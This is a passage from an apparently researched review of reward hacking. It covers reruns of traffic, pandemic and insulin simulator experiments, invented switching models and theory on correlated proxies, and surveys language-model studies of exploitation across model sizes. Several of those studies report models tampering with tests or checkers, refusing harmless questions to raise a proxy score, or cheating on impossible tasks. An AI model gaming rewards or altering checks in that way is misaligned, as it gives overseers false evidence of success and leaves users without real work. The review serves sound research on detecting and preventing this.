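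The base policies imitate the standard model of human driving for traffic, a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies for the pandemic, and a conventional controller for insulin. The table gives the median true reward over the five seeds, in thousands for traffic and insulin. A score closer to zero is better.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy, no penalty | Trained on true reward |
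|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The units differ between tasks, so the losses are easier to compare as multiples of the available improvement. In the traffic task, training on the true reward improved on the base policy by 1,350, while training on the proxy lost 55,100, about 41 times as much. The loss was about 18 times the available improvement in the insulin task and 1.8 times in the pandemic task.

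Results are also much more consistent across seeds in some tasks than in others. The loss in traffic is about 16 times the standard deviation across seeds, and the loss in the pandemic task is about 2.5 times. These results leave little doubt that rewarding average speed can lead to a disastrous traffic policy. They also support the claim that ignoring political cost does harm in the pandemic task, though the results there vary more between agents.

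### How true reward falls as the penalty weakens

Laidlaw and colleagues report the true reward at every coefficient they tried, which shows the shape of each drop. The penalty in the next table is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The penalty weakens down the table, and the rewards are again medians in thousands.

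| Traffic: coefficient | Traffic: true reward | Insulin: coefficient | Insulin: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −1.73 | 0.015 | −84.1 |
| 0.0005 | −1.52 | 0.006 | −154.5 |
| 0.00025 | −1.33 | 0.003 | −270.0 |
| 0.0001 | −45.72 | 0.0015 | −459.9 |
| 0.00005 | −49.99 | 0.0006 | −590.0 |

In traffic, true reward improves as the penalty weakens, reaches its best value under this type of penalty, and then collapses at the next step. Someone who had seen only the first three rows would have expected a weaker penalty to help. Pan and colleagues warned about this failure of extrapolation, although they varied something other than the penalty. In the insulin task, true reward gets worse at every step in the table, so a developer would have had several warnings before the worst result.

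#### Six ways to measure the departure

The shape also depends on how the penalty measures departure from the base policy. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one. Chi-squared (χ²) divergence averages the ratio itself, minus one. If the base policy takes an action 1% of the time and the new policy takes it 50% of the time, the ratio is 50, which counts as about 3.9 under KL and 49 under χ². χ² therefore penalises actions that are rare under the base policy far more heavily than KL does.

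The penalty can also compare occupancy, which is how often each policy reaches a given state or takes a given action there. A driver who starts braking slightly more often may end up in very different traffic, even though their actions are nearly the same as before.

The table shows the largest fall in median true reward, in thousands, between neighbouring coefficients as the penalty weakens. The stronger coefficient is always 2 or 2.5 times the weaker one.

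| What the penalty compares | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, KL | −1.33 to −45.72 | −270.0 to −459.9 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 to −50.84 | −94.2 to −580.7 |
| States, KL | −1.34 to −59.96 | −332.3 to −511.1 |
| States, χ² | −2.18 to −42.24 | −263.9 to −484.2 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 to −53.39 | −181.6 to −364.3 |
| States and actions, χ² | −1.35 to −54.35 | −55.2 to −93.3 |

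In the traffic task, results collapse in one step under all six penalties, and that step always accounts for more than 70% of the distance between the best median and the result without a penalty. In the insulin task, the largest step accounts for at most about 40% of that distance under five of the penalties, but 93% under the action-based χ² penalty. So the same task, with the same rewards, can decline gradually or abruptly depending on which penalty the researchers vary. The abrupt insulin result should be treated with some caution because only one coefficient, the smallest they tried, lies beyond the drop.

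The lack of intermediate results in traffic is even stronger evidence of a sharp drop. Across all six penalties, none of the 60 combinations of penalty and coefficient has a median between −2.5 thousand and −42 thousand. In insulin, by contrast, the medians fill most of the range between good and bad. These intermediate medians do not come from mixing good seeds with bad ones. At one coefficient, the median is −364.3 thousand with a standard deviation of only 5.8 thousand, so the seeds gave similar intermediate results.

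These insulin agents were trained with PPO, unlike those in the original study. Their decline was mostly gradual, which is evidence against the idea that PPO makes every drop sharp.

#### Seeds that disagree near the threshold

In the traffic environment, runs that differ only in their random seed can end up on opposite sides of the collapse. With the χ² penalty on states and actions, a coefficient of 0.00002 gives a median score of −1.35 thousand but a standard deviation of 30.28 thousand. Five seeds would produce almost exactly this spread if three scored around −1.35 thousand and two around −57 thousand, the score without any penalty. The published tables do not give individual scores, but it is hard to get such a large spread around such a good median any other way.

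This resembles the invented example in which the chance of blocking the ramp rises. Each agent seems to do one of two very different things, and near the threshold luck in training determines which. The range where agents differ is narrow, since at twice that coefficient the standard deviation is only 0.06 thousand, and at half of it the median has already collapsed.

The pandemic results show why a median or a single run can mislead. Under the action-based KL penalty, median true reward stays between −12.3 and −12.2 as the coefficient falls from 0.06 to 0.006, then drops to −23.51 at 0.003. The standard deviation increases earlier, from 0.14 at a coefficient of 0.03 to 9.27 at 0.012, which means at least one seed was already performing far worse while the median had barely changed. A researcher who ran one seed per setting would probably have missed this.

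True reward in the pandemic task doesn't always fall as the penalty weakens. Under the action-based χ² penalty, it drops from −12.45 to −34.16 from one coefficient to the next, stays low at the following one, then rises to −17.60 at the weakest penalty. Given this variation, the task is better evidence for a sudden loss of reliability than for a clean threshold.

### What the reruns can't settle

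Lowering the penalty coefficient doesn't make an agent more capable in Pan and colleagues' sense. The network stays the same size and could represent the same policies at every coefficient. The coefficient only changes how much the agent gains by using them. A sharp collapse when the penalty weakens makes a sharp collapse with network size more plausible, but it can't confirm the thresholds in the original plots.

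The agents also started from copies of the base policy, so each one began with ordinary behaviour. An agent that has to abandon a working strategy may switch more abruptly than one trained from scratch.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose many of the training settings so that the agents would optimize the proxy properly and reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. That makes sense for testing a remedy, but it means the large losses in all three tasks are little evidence of how often reward hacking would occur under settings chosen for other reasons.

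The insulin rerun reverses the original rewards, so its proxy rewards saving money on insulin and its true reward measures health risk. The fall to −599.0 thousand shows that an agent can do great harm by withholding insulin to save money. Because the rewards are reversed, the rerun is not a replication and doesn't support the original finding that larger networks spend too much on treatment. The gradual decline in both versions is a coincidence, since the two problems are different.

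Two of the four marked transitions, those for lane changes and for speed near the merge, don't appear in these reruns, so the evidence for them still comes from the original plots.

#### Further runs in 2026

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained agents on the same three tasks, also with five seeds and the reversed insulin rewards. Their method trains the agent to do well under the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation between proxy and true reward. They found that it did better in the worst case than the occupancy penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues. They compared training methods rather than network sizes, so their results can't show where a capability threshold lies.

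Their work does raise a question about the occupancy results above. Computing an occupancy penalty requires a second network that learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the original code trained this network too little, so its estimates were inaccurate and agents still reached situations that the base policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues had checked the network's output against exact values in the insulin task and found a good match. If the estimates were poor in the traffic task, the coefficients at which its occupancy-based curves collapse are unreliable. The action-based penalties don't need the second network, and the traffic curves also collapse in one step under those penalties.

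Liu and colleagues also list the weights in their version of the pandemic reward, which the 2022 paper leaves out. Infections and political cost each have a weight of 10, the level of restrictions 0.1 and the smoothness of changes 0.01. The terms have different scales, so the weights don't directly show how much each one matters. But political cost is the only term missing from the proxy, and an agent trained well on the proxy should do at least as well as the base policy on the other terms combined. Most or all of the drop in true reward must then come from the political term, and a designer who gave it a small enough weight would see no drop.

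A direct test of the original claim would vary network size again, with many seeds at each size. Counting how many agents block the ramp at each size would show whether the switch happens at a threshold or only becomes more likely as networks grow. The test looks feasible. Liu and colleagues report that training a traffic agent with the original occupancy penalty takes about five hours on a single graphics card. At that speed, training ten seeds at each of ten network sizes would take about three weeks for the average-speed proxy, though the largest networks might be slower. The pandemic task, at 14 hours per agent, would take about two months.

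## Why a gradual gain in capability can cause a sudden fall in true reward

True reward can fall suddenly while capability grows smoothly if agents have two distinct ways to behave and the one that earns more proxy reward changes as capability grows. A small invented model shows how this happens, and variants of it show when the decline would be gradual instead and whether a developer could predict it.

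### A switch between two behaviours

Let c stand for capability on an arbitrary scale. Ordinary behaviour earns 6 + c on both the proxy and the true reward, so a more capable agent does the job better. An exploit earns 2 + 3c on the proxy and −10 on the true reward. The agent picks whichever earns more proxy reward.

At c = 1, ordinary behaviour earns a proxy reward of 7 and the exploit earns 5. Both earn 8 at c = 2, and beyond that point the exploit earns more. An agent that maximises proxy reward therefore switches to the exploit at c = 2, and its true reward falls from 8 to −10. Proxy reward doesn't jump at the switch, but its slope rises from 1 to 3.

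The agent's proxy reward is always the higher of two continuous lines, so it is continuous too. True reward is not continuous, because the agent doesn't use it to choose between behaviours. Where the lines cross, the agent is indifferent between two behaviours whose true rewards differ by 18 points.

The size of the fall does not depend on the size of the change in slope. If the exploit earned 5.8 + 1.1c on the proxy, the lines would still cross at c = 2 and true reward would still fall by 18. But at c = 3 the proxy reward would be 9.1 instead of 9, a difference that random variation in training could easily hide.

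The model assumes that the exploit gains more from capability than ordinary behaviour does, but some exploits gain less. If ordinary behaviour earned 2 + 3c on the proxy and the exploit earned 6 + c, agents would use the exploit when c was below 2 and ordinary behaviour when c was above 2. Halting the plane in Riverraid may be an exploit of this kind.

It also assumes that the agent always takes the better-scoring option. Suppose instead that it exploits with probability 1/(1 + e^(kd)), where d is how much higher ordinary behaviour scores on the proxy and k measures how strictly the agent follows the score. At c = 1.5, d is 1. With k = 1, the agent exploits 27% of the time and its average true reward is 2.8, compared with 7.5 for ordinary behaviour. With k = 5, it exploits 0.7% of the time and the average is 7.4, so there is almost no warning before the crossing point when the agent follows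 the score strictly.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) provides some evidence for this mechanism in small language models. Its models solved problems legitimately for a while and then went back to hacking. The experiment capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each training update, at levels from 50 down to 10, and hacking returned sooner when the cap was lower. In the switching model, cutting the reward for ordinary behaviour from 6 + c to 4 + c has the same effect, because it moves the crossing point from c = 2 to c = 1. The experiment varied the reward rather than the size of the network, so it supports the idea of a switch but not of a capability threshold.

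### An exploit out of reach, and a dial

In the late-exploit variant, the payoffs are the same, but agents can't find or carry out the exploit until c = 3. The exploit would have earned more proxy reward even at somewhat lower c, so when agents switch to it, proxy reward jumps from 9 to 11 and true reward falls from 9 to −10.

The dial variant has only one behaviour, x, and agents push it as far as they can, so x = c. The proxy reward is x and the true reward is x − x²/4. True reward peaks at 1 when x = 2, returns to 0 at x = 4 and keeps falling. This variant has no threshold, because each agent does slightly more of what the previous one did.

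Each cell gives the proxy reward followed by the true reward.

| Capability | Switching model | Late exploit | Dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 / 7.0 | 7.0 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 0.75 |
| 1.9 | 7.9 / 7.9 | 7.9 / 7.9 | 1.9 / 1.00 |
| 2.1 | 8.3 / −10 | 8.1 / 8.1 | 2.1 / 1.00 |
| 2.9 | 10.7 / −10 | 8.9 / 8.9 | 2.9 / 0.80 |
| 3.1 | 11.3 / −10 | 11.3 / −10 | 3.1 / 0.70 |

### How averaging hides a jump

Chance affects when an agent finds an exploit during training. Suppose the agent in the late-exploit variant finds it at a different capability with each seed, and these capabilities are spread evenly between c = 2 and c = 6.

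| Capability | Share of seeds that exploit | True reward of the other seeds | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 25% | 9 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 75% | 11 | −4.75 |
| 6 | 100% | – | −10 |

The mean falls by 4 or 5 points at each step, as it would in a gradual decline, but each seed falls by at least 18 points at the step where it switches. At c = 4 the mean is 0, but half the agents score 10 and half score −10. Plotting each seed as a separate dot would show the two groups.

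Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in real networks, though for skills rather than exploits. They trained small language models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped while the mean rose more smoothly. The split remained under a continuous measure of error, so pass-or-fail scoring didn't cause it.

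The successful group first appeared at a size well below the one where most runs succeeded. If the same is true of exploits, a few small agents will find one well before agents reach the size where most do, so training many small agents would be a useful early check.

### How much warning the curves give

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* claims that phase transitions come with little warning and that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety.

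In the switching model, both claims hold for someone who watches only the two reward curves. True reward rises in a straight line up to c = 2. Extending that line to c = 3 predicts a true reward of 9, but the actual value is −10. The proxy curve bends upwards only at the switch. In the late-exploit variant, the proxy curve jumps, also at the same point as true reward falls. A developer could treat any sudden gain in proxy reward as a reason to inspect the agent's behaviour before deploying it, but many sudden gains will be real improvements.

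In the dial variant, by contrast, the proxy curve is a straight line throughout, so it shows no sign of trouble even after true reward starts to fall. The warning is in the true reward curve, where the gains shrink well before the fall. Between c = 0 and c = 1.5, successive increases of 0.5 in c add 0.44, 0.31 and 0.19 to true reward. Extending that pattern predicts one more small gain and then a loss, which is what happens.

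The claim about extrapolation is modest, because one misleading trend is enough to support it. The claim about warning is too strong if it covers everything a developer could measure. In the switching model, the exploit's shortfall on the proxy is 4 − 2c, so a developer who measured 2 at c = 1 and 1 at c = 1.5 could predict the switch at c = 2. To do this, someone has to think of the exploit and test how much proxy reward it would earn. In the late-exploit variant, the same test can predict when the exploit starts to earn more proxy reward than the alternative, but not when an agent will find it.

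The published curves fit the late-exploit variant best, since Pan and colleagues report that proxy reward rises rapidly at the transitions as true reward drops. The match is weak evidence, because a change of slope can look like a jump when the tested networks are widely spaced. In the switching model, for example, testing networks only at c = 1.5 and c = 3 would show proxy reward rising from 7.5 to 11, with no measurements in between.

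The traffic task gives another reason to favour a late exploit as the explanation. Small networks can already represent constant braking, so they probably miss it because training doesn't lead them to it. Holding the ramp car still in the simulator and measuring average speed could therefore have revealed this exploit without training a large network.

The insulin result and the Riverraid test of longer training look more like the dial. In traffic, finer control lowered true reward and left the proxy roughly constant, which resembles the version of the switching model in which the slope barely changes.

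Recent work on language models has found warning signs outside the reward curves. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained models to write code in environments with known loopholes. It defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploited a loophole. A simulator built from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the onset for eight training set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model, with a typical error of 11.3%. Predicting from five real runs of the larger model in the same set-up gave an error of 23.5%.

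This is an exception to the claim of little warning, but only for exploits that the small models had already found. A simulator fitted to runs from below c = 3 in the late-exploit variant would have no examples of hacking in its data. Deng and colleagues also found that the onset of hacking depends on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, as well as the model's initial rate of hacking.

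*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a signal that may come earlier. On average, a score from direct probes of the model passed 0.35 near training step 124, and sustained hacking began near step 164. The 40-step lead depends on where the researchers set the thresholds for the score and for sustained hacking. But the score also helped predict later hacking among models that were hacking little at the time, when a warning is most useful.

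A developer needs some measure other than the proxy to detect a decline like the dial's. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the onset as the step at which two signals have both passed set thresholds: the gap between the proxy and a cleaner reward, and the amount of shortcut behaviour. The paper uses this rule because judging noisy curves by eye is not reproducible. The same criticism applies to transition lines placed by eye.

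### Why a well-correlated proxy can still fail

A proxy that correlates strongly with the true reward may still lead to reward hacking. In the test described in the section on traffic, Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the two rewards correlated positively across repeated runs of the same policy. Only average speed on the merge network had a negative correlation.

The proxy and true rewards can be positively correlated within each policy even if the true reward falls disastrously from one policy to another. In an invented example, three runs of an ordinary policy earn 7, 8 and 9 on both rewards, with the differences due to luck. Three runs of an exploiting policy earn 10, 11 and 12 on the proxy and −11, −10 and −9 on the true reward. The correlation is 1 within each policy but −0.83 across all six runs, and the second figure is the one that matters when training moves an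 agent from one policy to the other.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much protection a correlation under ordinary behaviour does give. Their result compares a new policy π with a base policy π₀:

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, P) − J(π₀, P)] / σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²) }

J is the return defined in the opening section, R is the true reward and P is the proxy. The left-hand side is the change in true reward, and the first term in the braces is the change in proxy reward. Dividing by σ_R and σ_P, the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, puts both changes on a common scale. The correlation r between the two rewards must be positive, and is also measured under the base policy, using rewards at individual moments rather than over whole runs.

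The remaining symbol is the χ² divergence, the measure of departure from the base policy that the previous section introduced:

χ² = E[ μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1 ]

Here μ(s, a) is the share of time the new policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The base policy's share is μ₀(s, a), and E is the average over what the new policy does.

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. An agent can raise the remainder without helping the designer, but only by changing which situations it visits and what it does there. The square-root term is the most it can gain this way, so any further proxy gain must come from the true reward.

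If the correlation r is 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy that stays fairly close to the base policy might have a χ² of 4 and gain 1.5 standard deviations of proxy reward. True reward must then rise by at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If a different policy spends half its time in a situation that takes up only 0.01% of the base policy's time, as a car that parks on a ramp might, its χ² is about 2,500. If it gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward, the bound is (2 − 0.6 × 50)/0.8 = −35, so the theorem allows true reward to fall by as much as 35 standard deviations.

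A better proxy would not restore the guarantee, since the bound for the second policy is still about −5 even with a correlation of 0.99. If the base policy never enters the situation, the theorem doesn't apply, because the base policy's behaviour contains no information about the rewards there.

The theorem identifies where the guarantee ends, but true reward may keep rising well beyond that point, so the theorem doesn't predict a jump or a turning point. It does explain why an exploit can be so damaging even when ordinary behaviour gave no reason to distrust the proxy.

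### Theories that predict a turning point

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains reward hacking with geometry. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. In a finite environment, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never choose at random. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

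In a simple invented example, an agent controls two numbers, x between 0 and 1 and y between 0 and 3. The proxy reward is x + y and the true reward is 2x − y. The agent starts at x = 0, y = 0 and moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest, which raises x and y equally until both reach 1. True reward rises from 0 to 1 along the way. Since x can't go any higher, the agent then increases only y until it reaches 3. Proxy reward rises from 2 to 4 during this stage, while true reward falls from 1 to −1.

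The path bends at the edge but stays continuous, so this account predicts a turning point but no jump as optimization gets stronger. Jumps can occur when the proxy changes. If the proxy is x + wy, the policy that scores best on it is at y = 3 for any positive w and at y = 0 for any negative w. As w passes through zero, the true reward of that policy drops from 2 to −1. Capability has the same role as w in the switching model, because it changes which behaviour scores best.

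Karwowski and colleagues tested their theory in small artificial environments such as grids, and true reward fell after a peak in 19.3% of experiments. That figure includes any fall, however small, so it doesn't measure how often falls are sharp. The experiments varied how strictly the agent optimized the proxy, not the size of a network.

Their work gives a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls, without having to measure the true reward. The designer needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below a level set by that angle. In the flat example, the angle is about 72 degrees and the level is 1.34. The agent gains 1.41 per unit on the way to the edge and 1 along it, so training stops at the edge, where true reward peaks. The rule prevented every fall in their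 tests, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

The underlying theorem applies to any two policies, including two agents of different sizes trained separately. If a larger agent behaves very differently from a smaller one but earns only slightly more proxy reward, it would score lower than the smaller one under some true reward within the allowed angle. In principle, a developer could flag such a switch in behavior before deployment, even if the proxy curve looked smooth. But this requires estimating how often each agent reaches every situation, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment and gives noisy results.

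Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study a different kind of optimization, in which a language model drafts n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. They prove that as n grows, the average true reward can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the point where a rise turns into a fall the hacking threshold. This point is the top of a smooth curve, so the fall begins gradually.

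The curve is smooth even if the scoring error is abrupt. Suppose that proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that an answer's true quality equals its score up to 0.95 but is zero above that. The average true reward is then

n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n + 1)

This is 0.45 for one draft, peaks at 0.62 for four, and falls to 0.52 for ten and 0.07 for fifty. Each extra draft only slightly raises the chance that one of the bad answers wins. The model that writes the drafts also never changes, so no new exploits become available. Khalaf and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out a jump when a larger network replaces a smaller one.

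True reward can rise before it falls if the model rarely produces the outputs that the proxy overrates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculates this exactly for a model with five possible outputs. When the proxy overrates two outputs that the model produces only 4% of the time in total, choosing the draft with the highest proxy score out of n raises true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 as n increases, then lowers it towards 0.10. The error can therefore stay hidden through a long period of real improvement. When the proxy instead overrates an output that the model already produces half the time, true reward falls from the start, so the error shows up in the first tests.

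## Whether more capable language models exploit proxies more

More capable language models do not consistently exploit proxies more. When researchers trained models of several sizes on the same flawed reward, the larger ones exploited it less in some experiments, about as much in others, and sometimes more. When researchers tested successive generations of finished models on the same tasks, exploitation rose steeply and then fell steeply.

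Capability also means different things in these studies. It can be the number of parameters, the length of training on the proxy, or the general ability of a newer product. Newer products also differ from older ones in training data, training methods and safeguards, so only a comparison of sizes within one model family resembles the network-size tests by Pan and colleagues. Even a clear rise in proxy exploitation would count as a threshold only if it happened within a narrow range of capability.

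### Smooth curves from a simulated judge

Developers often train a language model against a learned reward model, which is a proxy for the true reward, people's actual judgement. Collecting enough human judgements to track the true reward is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on those labels to serve as the proxies.

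The researchers optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n drafts. They measured how far this moved the language model's behaviour from its starting point by the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The change in true reward followed one formula for each method:

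Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α reflects how much true reward early optimization adds, and β reflects how quickly exploiting the proxy reduces that gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The second formula probably fails very close to the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

True reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It then declines slowly. Best-of-n loses its whole gain only at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning only at about 2.7 times its own.

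The number of drafts determines the distance for best-of-n, because KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Drafts | Distance d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Losing a third of the gain after the peak takes about 400 times as many drafts as reaching the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, then checked it on up to 60,000. This makes the smoothness more convincing than if they had fitted the curve to all the results.

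The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Using GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward, it found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

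These results are the main contrast to the sharp drops in the simulators, but each curve follows one language model as optimization against a proxy gets stronger. That makes them closer to the Riverraid test of longer training than to a comparison of small and large networks. Averaging over many prompts may also hide abrupt changes in individual answers, just as averaging over seeds can hide a jump.

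#### What changed with size

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. They also found that more preference data helped, but they gave no explicit law for this effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes.

Later evidence on reward-model size is less consistent. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight published reward models, ranging from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other was written to exploit the reward model. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than a 3-billion-parameter one in most categories. The two come from different model families, so they differ in more than size, but someone choosing among published reward models couldn't rely on size alone.

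Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the policy, the language model being optimized, which is closer to what Pan and colleagues varied. They compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization. True reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy for both sizes, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also almost the same, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster.

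Gao and colleagues compared two policies that differ fivefold in size, a much narrower range than in the simulators. Two sizes aren't enough to show whether there is a threshold between them or beyond them, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation. They also warn that models able to manipulate a proxy deliberately might cause "phase changes that break the trends", but their own models were too weak to test this.

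### Several sizes trained on the same flawed reward

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest language-model counterpart to the original experiment. They trained four sizes of one model family to answer questions about images and to refuse dangerous requests. The proxy scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals, so models could raise their scores by refusing harmless questions. A much larger model judged whether each answer was an exploit.

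| Parameters | Answers judged to be exploits |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

Exploitation fell with each increase in model size, most sharply between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training on the proxy still did harm at the largest size, where 54.9% of answers were worse than those the model gave before reinforcement learning.

The trend also depended on the training algorithm. Yao and colleagues ran a harsher test in which the proxy rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalized every other response. With the DAPO algorithm, the exploitation rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. It stayed at 67–68% with RLOO and between 48% and 53% with GRPO. A study that used only one of these algorithms could therefore have concluded either that larger models exploit the proxy much less or that size hardly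 matters.

Refusing to answer takes no skill, so even the smallest model could exploit this proxy. The experiment therefore can't show whether larger models discover exploits that smaller ones can't, which is the concern raised by the simulator results.

In a medical task, exploitation was about the same at every model size. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak AI grader that checked answers against a list of criteria. All three reached similar proxy rewards. A stronger panel of graders gave the larger models higher scores, but the share of the weak grader's newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose at a comparable rate for all three models.

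#### Small models that cheat and large ones that don't

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which a model could either find the answer or tamper with the problem or its checker. Of eight small models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. One was the 3-billion-parameter version of the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model, while the 7-billion-parameter version learned to solve the puzzles instead.

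The order reversed when the models first learned from another model's worked solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. After further reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model cheated on more than 96% of problems in the final evaluation. In the newer Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at between 80% and 90% during training, while the 4-billion-parameter one stayed below 20%, as did a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly cheated at all, which weakens the evidence from the other models that larger models exploit more.

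Further tests suggest that small models could cheat, but that too small a share of the solutions they learned from had cheated. Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of worked solutions at 2,000 and raised the share that cheated to between 5% and 20%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had previously cheated only modestly reached a cheating rate of about 80% at every share in that range, though more slowly at 5%. A size threshold found when 1.2% of the solutions cheated would therefore have moved or disappeared with different training data.

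In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics chips, rewarding correct output and speed. A 7-billion-parameter model cheated and failed to learn the task, so they switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that could earn some reward from the start without cheating. The study is sometimes read as evidence that a larger model solves the problem of proxy exploitation.

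The researchers switched models for practical reasons, not to run a controlled comparison. The two models had different training histories, and the researchers added strict checks against cheating. The paper doesn't show how often the larger model would have cheated without those checks. Its reasoning is still useful because it identifies a way for capability to reduce exploitation, since a model that never succeeds honestly can learn only from exploits.

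### Finding exploits and not needing them

A more capable model is better at finding exploits and also better at doing the task, and these pull in opposite directions. A simple model of the two effects, which assumes that a language model tries honest work first, is

exploitation rate = (1 − h) · f · w

Here h is the chance of solving a task honestly, f is the chance of finding a working exploit after failing, and w is the chance of using it. In the invented figures below, w is 100%.

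| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an ordinary task honestly | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Finds an exploit | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Exploits ordinary tasks | 8% | 30% | 9% |
| Exploits tasks that are half as likely to be solved honestly | 9% | 45% | 50% |
| Exploits impossible tasks | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Exploits ordinary tasks if every model can find the exploit | 80% | 50% | 10% |

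Exploitation can rise, fall, or rise and then fall across the same three models. The last row resembles the refusal experiment, in which the exploit was easy and larger models used it less.

#### When honest work gets harder

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) varied the difficulty of three puzzles while leaving the same exploits available. The researchers planted the exploits themselves, so software could record each use without a judge. Across most of the five models and three puzzles, the exploitation rate rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination of model, puzzle and difficulty had only ten runs, so the individual rates are imprecise, but the upward trend is consistent with a fall in h.

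The two small models in *From Rebound to Remedy* returned to cheating sooner when the experiment limited reward for honest work. Problem difficulty also affected them. On easier programming problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving honestly and never returned to cheating, while the 3-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems and did return. The larger model's greater ability at the task protected it, at least during that training run.

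In the same study, both models often tried to tamper with the tests during roughly the first ten training steps, but they usually failed because their programs couldn't pass even the altered tests. They then made honest attempts for about fifteen steps before finding a version of the exploit that worked. This happened with all five seeds. The change was fairly abrupt, but it occurred during training in models of fixed size, so it was not a threshold in model size.

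#### When honest success is impossible

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. Honest success was impossible, so h is zero in the formula and only f and w remain. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76% of tasks in one set based on real software projects.

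Two newer and more capable Claude models were an exception, cheating less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Honest success was impossible, so it can't explain their lower rate. The newer models were probably less willing to cheat.

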